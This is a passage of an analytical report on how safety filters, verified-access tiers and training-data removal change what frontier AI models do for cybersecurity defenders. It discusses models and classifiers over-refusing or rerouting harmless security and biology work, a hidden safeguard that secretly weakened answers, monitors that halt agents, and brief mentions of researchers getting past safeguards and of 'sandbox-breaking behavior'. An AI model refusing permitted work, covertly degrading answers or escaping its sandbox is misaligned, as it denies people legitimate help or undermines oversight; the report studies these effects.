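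Compression adds more uncertainty. To run large models on modest hardware, people often store each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16, which introduces small errors. Li and colleagues used compressed versions of all four models, with the same type of compression within each pair. David and Gervais matched compression where they could, but different people had compressed the original and the copy of the smaller Gemma. In an early trial, Fafuła used a pair compressed in two different ways and got a striking result that disappeared with uncompressed models.

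The settings may also have affected the results. Li and colleagues had the Gemma models always choose the most probable next word, whereas Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* recommends a setting with a good deal of randomness. Both versions used the same setting, but it may have hurt one more than the other.

Low scores make all these problems worse. When a model succeeds in one run out of 150, a small difference in formatting can multiply its score several times. Repeating a task five times also gives less information than testing five different tasks. When David and Gervais allowed for this, the chance of seeing such a large gap between equally good models was about 2% for the larger Gemma and 3% for the smaller one, so the gaps are probably real. But neither size of Gemma, with or without its refusals, ever demonstrated a flaw or verified a patch, so the experiment can't show whether safety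 tuning makes any difference on those tasks.

### What a cleaner pair would look like

A developer could settle much of this by taking a model that had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse, and training two versions of it. One would get safety training, and the other would get the same amount of training on harmless requests. Any difference between them would then come from the safety training rather than the extra practice. This comparison would also reveal skills that safety training had erased, which a comparison with a refusal-reduced copy would not.

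Both versions would need the same chat template and tool format, and neither should be compressed. The developer would test them on security tasks and ordinary programming tasks of similar difficulty, wording the security requests in both neutral and professional language. Repeating the training a few times would show how much two versions differ by chance.

The tasks should also be easy enough that the models succeed about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$ between two success rates near $p$, at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

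$$n\approx\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

tasks. For a difference of five points around 50%, this comes to about 1,570 tasks per model, far more than the 177 in Li's Java test. Giving both versions the same tasks would reduce the number somewhat.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) comes close to this design in one respect, because its researchers trained versions of a model on refusals that included or left out different components, instead of editing a finished model. The versions performed almost equally on six tests of general knowledge, common sense, reasoning and school mathematics. But none of the tests involved code, and the study compared styles of refusal training, not training with and without it.

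A more relevant comparison is between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for security specialists. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that the Cyber version completes 95.0% of requests for advanced security work, such as developing chains of exploits, compared with 1.5% for Sol. Yet according to The Next Web, the Cyber version did worse than Sol at discovering vulnerabilities and writing reports, which OpenAI attributed to shorter and less detailed write-ups. So a model that refuses far less can still give weaker answers. But the two versions may differ in more than their safety training, so this comparison doesn't isolate its effect either.

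Outsiders could build a cleaner pair of models from the published training stages of a model such as Olmo 3, but the version Karouzos and colleagues studied has only 7 billion parameters. The Qwen model in David and Gervais's experiment is the same size and rarely succeeded with or without its refusals, so a small Olmo model would need much easier security tasks for the comparison to be informative.

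## Filters, access tiers and data removal

A user can get worse help from a model whose weights have not changed. Companies now use safety classifiers to stop some requests to their strongest models, and users can easily mistake the effect for damage to the model. In July 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 insisted that it had become less intelligent. According to the blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, an outside testing firm showed within a day that the weights were the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to a weaker model.

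### How a filter handles a request

Fable 5.1, the September 2026 version, has a two-stage filter. A probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then checks the flagged conversations, and the system combines both results to decide whether to block each conversation. Anthropic trained this second model on examples of harmful exchanges and gave extra weight to long tasks in which Claude acts as an agent, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* describes the same two stages in Fable 5 at its June launch.

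The result of a block depends on how the user reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the request falls back to a weaker model, and the app tells the user which model answered. Programs that call the model directly get a refusal and a stated reason by default, though a developer can switch fallback on, as Anthropic (2026) explains in the system card for Fable 5. The same false alarm could therefore give an analyst using the app a slightly worse answer but stop an automated repair tool.

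### Why filters block harmless requests

Suppose a classifier estimates that a request has a probability $p$ of being harmful. Blocking a harmless request has a cost $C_F$, and letting a harmful one through has a cost $C_M$. Blocking is the better choice when $p\,C_M$ is greater than $(1-p)\,C_F$, which means when

$$p>\frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}$$

If a company thinks a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, it should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Most of the requests it blocks may then be harmless, even if the classifier estimates those chances accurately.

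Fallback makes each false alarm less damaging, because the user still gets an answer. But this also gives the company a reason to lower its threshold for blocking, which causes more false alarms. If fallback makes a false alarm 80% less damaging, the company should block anything with more than a 0.02% chance of being harmful.

Harmful requests are also rare, so most of the requests a filter blocks can be harmless. As an invented example, suppose 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful. A cautious filter catches 99 of them and flags 5% of the harmless requests, while a relaxed filter catches 90 and flags 0.5%. The cautious filter stops nine more harmful requests but blocks about 4,500 more harmless ones, and 98% of everything it blocks is harmless. If missing a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the company should still choose the cautious filter.

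Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones slip through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Moving the threshold for blocking reduces the number of harmless requests blocked only by letting more harmful ones through, and vice versa. To reduce both errors, a company has to build a classifier that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

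### One model with two names

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released the same model in two forms. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers. When a filter stopped a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the tier below, answered instead. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity filters for Mythos 5 and released it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software.

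Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, so safety training cannot explain any difference in their scores. On tests of skills such as developing exploits, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8. With fallback switched on, Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8. When it refused flagged requests instead, it made no progress.

Anthropic said in its launch post that it made the filters this broad because a model so good at finding and exploiting flaws could make attacks much easier and cheaper, and because many of the requests are dual-use. It also wanted to release the model soon and narrow the filters later, rather than wait until they were more precise. It reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

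That figure is a poor measure of the filter's effect on security work, because it averages over everyone who uses the model. Suppose 4% of sessions concern security and the filter interrupts 80% of them. Those interruptions affect 3.2% of all sessions, so the company could truthfully report a rate below 5% even though the filter interrupted most security analysts.

Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French programming site Developpez, reports complaints that the filters reacted to keywords and were set off by simple code analysis. A classifier can learn to rely heavily on particular words, even though the probe and classifier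 are more complicated than a list of forbidden words.

After Fable 5 returned to service in July, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity filter was meant to stop.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spreading malware, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other public models can't find | Block |
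| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, incident response, reverse-engineering malware | Allow |

By this list, the filter should not have rerouted Lee's work on incident response. Such mistakes do the most harm during a live attack, when a defender has little time to rephrase requests or check a weaker model's answers. But Lee was describing routine tasks, so his account doesn't show how often this happens in an emergency.

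The filter would apply by design to penetration testers, who attack a client's systems with permission to find their weaknesses, and to analysts looking for unusually well-hidden flaws. Anthropic blocked Fable 5 from searching for flaws that other public models couldn't find, which removed the model's advantage where it was greatest.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz defended the release, arguing that critics were comparing Fable with a product Anthropic would never have offered to the public: "The alternative to Fable was never Mythos. The alternative is Opus." Without Fable, someone who disliked being sent to Opus 5% of the time would have used Opus all the time. He also wanted Anthropic to reduce the 5% to 1% and then 0.1%, since very few requests are malicious.

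Mowshowitz is right about the choice Anthropic faced in June, and his argument applies well to programmers and lawyers, who gained a better model for most of their work. Security analysts gained much less, because Fable 5 was only about as good as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5 is still the right comparison for measuring how much ability the filter withholds, even if most people could never have had access to it.

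Anthropic first made its filters stricter and only later made them more precise. On June 12, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a new classifier, which Anthropic warned would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This may be why users thought the model itself had become worse that month.

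### A safeguard that users could not see

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that weakened its answers to requests about building advanced AI models, such as designing the systems that train them. Users were not told when it applied, so they could not tell whether a poor answer was a mistake or a restriction. Willison (2026) highlighted a passage in the original system card on measures that "limit Claude's effectiveness" for this work.

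Anthropic apologised and replaced this safeguard with a visible fallback on June 11, two days after launch. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, it said it had made the safeguard invisible so that it could target it more narrowly and affect very few harmless requests. Visible safeguards are easier to work around, so Anthropic expected to block more harmless requests while it improved the classifiers.

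Users may still be better off with more false alarms, because they can at least see when a fallback happens. Anthropic used the hidden safeguard only for AI development, not for security questions.

### Benchmark scores with and without fallback

The effect of a filter on a test score is easy to calculate. If it flags a share $f$ of the tasks, the score falls by

$$f\,(a_{\text{main}}-a_{\text{fallback}})$$

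where $a_{\text{main}}$ and $a_{\text{fallback}}$ are the success rates that the main model and the weaker model would have on the flagged tasks. If the filter refuses requests instead of rerouting them, $a_{\text{fallback}}$ is zero. The same filter can therefore cost very little or a great deal, depending on what happens after a request is flagged.

Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, depends heavily on how refusals are counted. The testing firm Vals AI ran the model with fallback switched on, so Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8's answers counted, ranking second among the models tested, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure, ranking 94th.

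The gap of 37.6 points consists entirely of questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after the filter had stopped Fable 5 from trying. The filter must therefore have flagged at least 37.6% of the questions. It can't have flagged more than 44.4%, because Fable 5 answered 55.56% of them correctly itself. Dividing Fable 5's correct answers by the questions it was allowed to attempt gives

$$\frac{55.56}{100-37.62}\approx 89\%$$

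at the lower limit for flagged questions, and 100% at the upper limit. Fable 5 was thus right at least 89% of the time when it answered. Its coverage had collapsed, but its answer quality was excellent, and a reader who saw only the score of 55.56% would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what the model knew.

On the Vals Index, which combines tests of economically useful work, the same change in scoring lowered Fable 5's result only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. A filter can evidently lower a model's score in one subject greatly while hardly changing its average across many.

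Other testers found very different rates of fallback:

| Source | What it counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions of all users | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a general index of ten tests | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for agents | About 35% |

These figures are compatible. Most of the fallbacks Artificial Analysis recorded came from science questions, which are more common in tests than in everyday use. The long tasks in Agents' Last Exam also give a filter many chances to make a mistake. If each step of a task has an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, 39% of 100-step tasks will have at least one.

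On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, while the tasks that the filter diverted to Opus 4.8 had a pass rate of 17.6%. The diverted tasks were probably not much harder, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 24.0% of the full set. The lower pass rate on diverted tasks therefore seems to come from using a weaker model. Fable 5's overall pass rate was 22.0%, but an average of its two rates, weighted for the 35% of tasks that were diverted, would be 21.0%, so the evaluators may have counted refusals and diverted tasks differently.

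Testers could also miss the switch. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded fallbacks in a separate log, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to see which model had done the work. The article's chart shows fallback on every task in ProgramBench, a programming test. Anyone who ran it without checking the logs would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's programming.

### Narrower filters in later versions

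Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on September 1, 2026, again had the same weights, but this time Anthropic reported both models' results in one table. As paddo points out, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of multi-step work in a Linux terminal, and Anthropic attributed the gap in a footnote to the cybersecurity filters, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

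This is the best available measurement of how much the filters reduce performance on ordinary technical work. The formula above implies that the filter interfered with at least 5.1% of the tasks, because a flagged task can't lose more than full marks. The true share was probably higher, since the fallback model would have completed some of the flagged tasks. Terminal work may be especially prone to false alarms because administrators and attackers use many of the same commands.

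Anthropic also changed what the filter is meant to stop. Anyone can use Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities, but the filter blocks the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software. Anthropic reasons that defenders normally have the source code of the software they protect and attackers often don't. The rule suits a company that checks its own code, but is less helpful to a hospital or bank that wants to check a program it bought.

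To measure false alarms, Anthropic sampled real security-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, but more than the filters on Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic had kept a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at attacks. The sample came from people already using Claude models with filters, so it may leave out defenders who had given up and gone elsewhere.

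The model's own training caused few of the refusals that users saw. With the filters off, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests in Anthropic's general test of sensitive subjects, and 0.34% when it ran with the standard instructions from Anthropic's chat app. Mythos 5.1 helped with 98.4% of legitimate security requests in a separate test without filters, so when Fable 5.1 refused a defender's request, the filter was more likely the cause than the model's training.

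Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. It then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier, without changing Fable 5's own training. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in August, though the classifier still blocked professional research in fields such as virology.

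Fable 5.2, released on November 9, continued this trend. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, the new version blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If the new filter does stop as much misuse on similar traffic, Anthropic now thinks it can safely allow at least 60% of the cybersecurity requests that Fable 5.1 blocked.

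Fable 5.2 blocks fewer requests, but it still blocks some defensive work, such as penetration testing and writing exploits. It also still sends flagged security requests to Opus 4.8, even though Anthropic has since released stronger Opus models. An analyst whose request is flagged in December 2026 therefore gets an answer from the same model as in June, and that model is now further behind the one the filter restricts.

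### Access for verified defenders

A filter can't distinguish a penetration tester from a criminal if both send the same request. Companies have tried to solve this by verifying users' identities. A verified identity is much harder to fake than a claim of authorisation, and it gives the company someone to hold responsible.

OpenAI had three levels of access by May 2026. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a defender who wants a working demonstration of a published flaw, to check that a fix works. The ordinary GPT-5.5 either shows a warning or offers safer help, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, the same model writes the demonstration but declines to run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialists, writes the demonstration and also runs it against a live system.

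In August, OpenAI reorganised this access into two tiers of a programme called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters around it. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained further to refuse less and to do better at some specialised tasks. OpenAI also tested Sol without filters and the older GPT-5.5-Cyber on the advanced security requests described earlier.

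| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, filters on | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, filters off (Daybreak Blue) | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber (Daybreak Red) | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference here, because Sol itself refuses nearly all of these requests. The filters may well block most of them too, but removing them helps very little while Sol still refuses. With Fable and Mythos, by contrast, lifting the filters accounts for most of the difference. A defender who runs into refusals therefore needs to know whether they come from the filters or the model before applying for access.

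The test consists of requests that sound like attacks, so it doesn't measure how much Daybreak Blue helps with its intended work, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to incidents. OpenAI acknowledges that its filters can block legitimate work of this kind. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from the leading companies' models.

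GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym, which tests turning known flaws into working exploits, and was also better at finding new flaws and judging their severity. Sol did better on ExploitBench, a harder test of exploit writing, within the standard limit of 300 steps, but the gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit. These results, and the weaker vulnerability reports from GPT-5.6-Cyber mentioned earlier, suggest that a defender with access to both models should choose between them task by task.

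OpenAI tightened access again with its next model, Astra, which it released on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A small group of testers got access to its advanced security abilities first, with Daybreak Blue members to follow. Astra also applies a stricter standard to users OpenAI has flagged as higher risk, so two people can send the same request and get different answers.

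OpenAI warned before the release that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended. One safeguard monitors the model for unauthorised actions and can interrupt legitimate work with no obvious connection to security, especially when an agent runs for a long time. In ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in programs that call the model directly, the task stops. A defender who relies on an automated agent during an attack could lose the agent partway through, even if the model never refuses a request.

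Anthropic's equivalent is its Cyber Verification Program. In September, Anthropic used it to offer approved defenders Opus 5 with looser filters, and promised to add Mythos 5.1 soon. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* set out plans to expand the programme, along with a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations could apply for access to Mythos through the expanded programme. Large customers outside the programme can use Mythos 5.2 indirectly through Claude Security, a product that scans their code and tracks repairs.

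How much a defender loses without Mythos depends on the work. In one of Anthropic's tests without filters, Mythos 5.1 found a memory error in open-source software in 78.7% of trials, and the cheaper Opus 5 did so in 79.4%. In a test of writing exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98.0% of trials and Opus 5 in 52.4%. Opus 5 might therefore be enough for a team that only needs to find and repair such memory errors, but a team that has to prove that a flaw is exploitable would be at a serious disadvantage without Mythos.

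A newer test suggests that Mythos may also be starting to outperform Opus at finding flaws. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, while Opus 5.5 without filters rediscovered 81.3%, about 150 fewer.

Verification also shifts the burden of the filters onto people who can't easily get approval. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, asks for legal commitments about how they will use the model, and since September has required individual members to log in with a physical security key. A large security company can easily meet these requirements, but a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project may not bother. A company that has never applied will probably not have access when an attack begins.

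### Removing attack material from training data

Filters and verification only work if the developer controls how people use the model. A company that publishes its model's weights can't enforce either, because anyone can run the model without them. It can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the new one still made about five-sixths of the improvement it would have made without the removal.

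Data removal reduces the model's ability, whereas a filter only blocks access to it. An access tier can't restore the missing 9.5 points for a verified defender, because the weights don't contain the knowledge needed. RLHF doesn't cause this loss, but an analyst could confuse it with the forgetting that preference training can cause, because they would see only that the model was somewhat worse at recognising how an attack works.

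The high remaining score suggests that much of hacking is ordinary technical skill. A model that understands how programs manage memory, how networks pass messages and how to debug unfamiliar code can work out many attacks without having read about them. A developer who wanted to lower the score much further would therefore probably have to remove material that ordinary programmers also need.

Moonshot's removal of attack material might already have had a small effect of this kind. Texts about attacks often explain in detail how software fails, which is useful to someone who only wants to write reliable code. A change in a hacking score can't show whether this happened, since a model could lose knowledge of attacks with or without losing a little general programming ability. To find out, a developer would need to train two versions of a model that differ only in whether the data includes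 the attack material, then compare them on everyday coding, repairing flaws and hacking.
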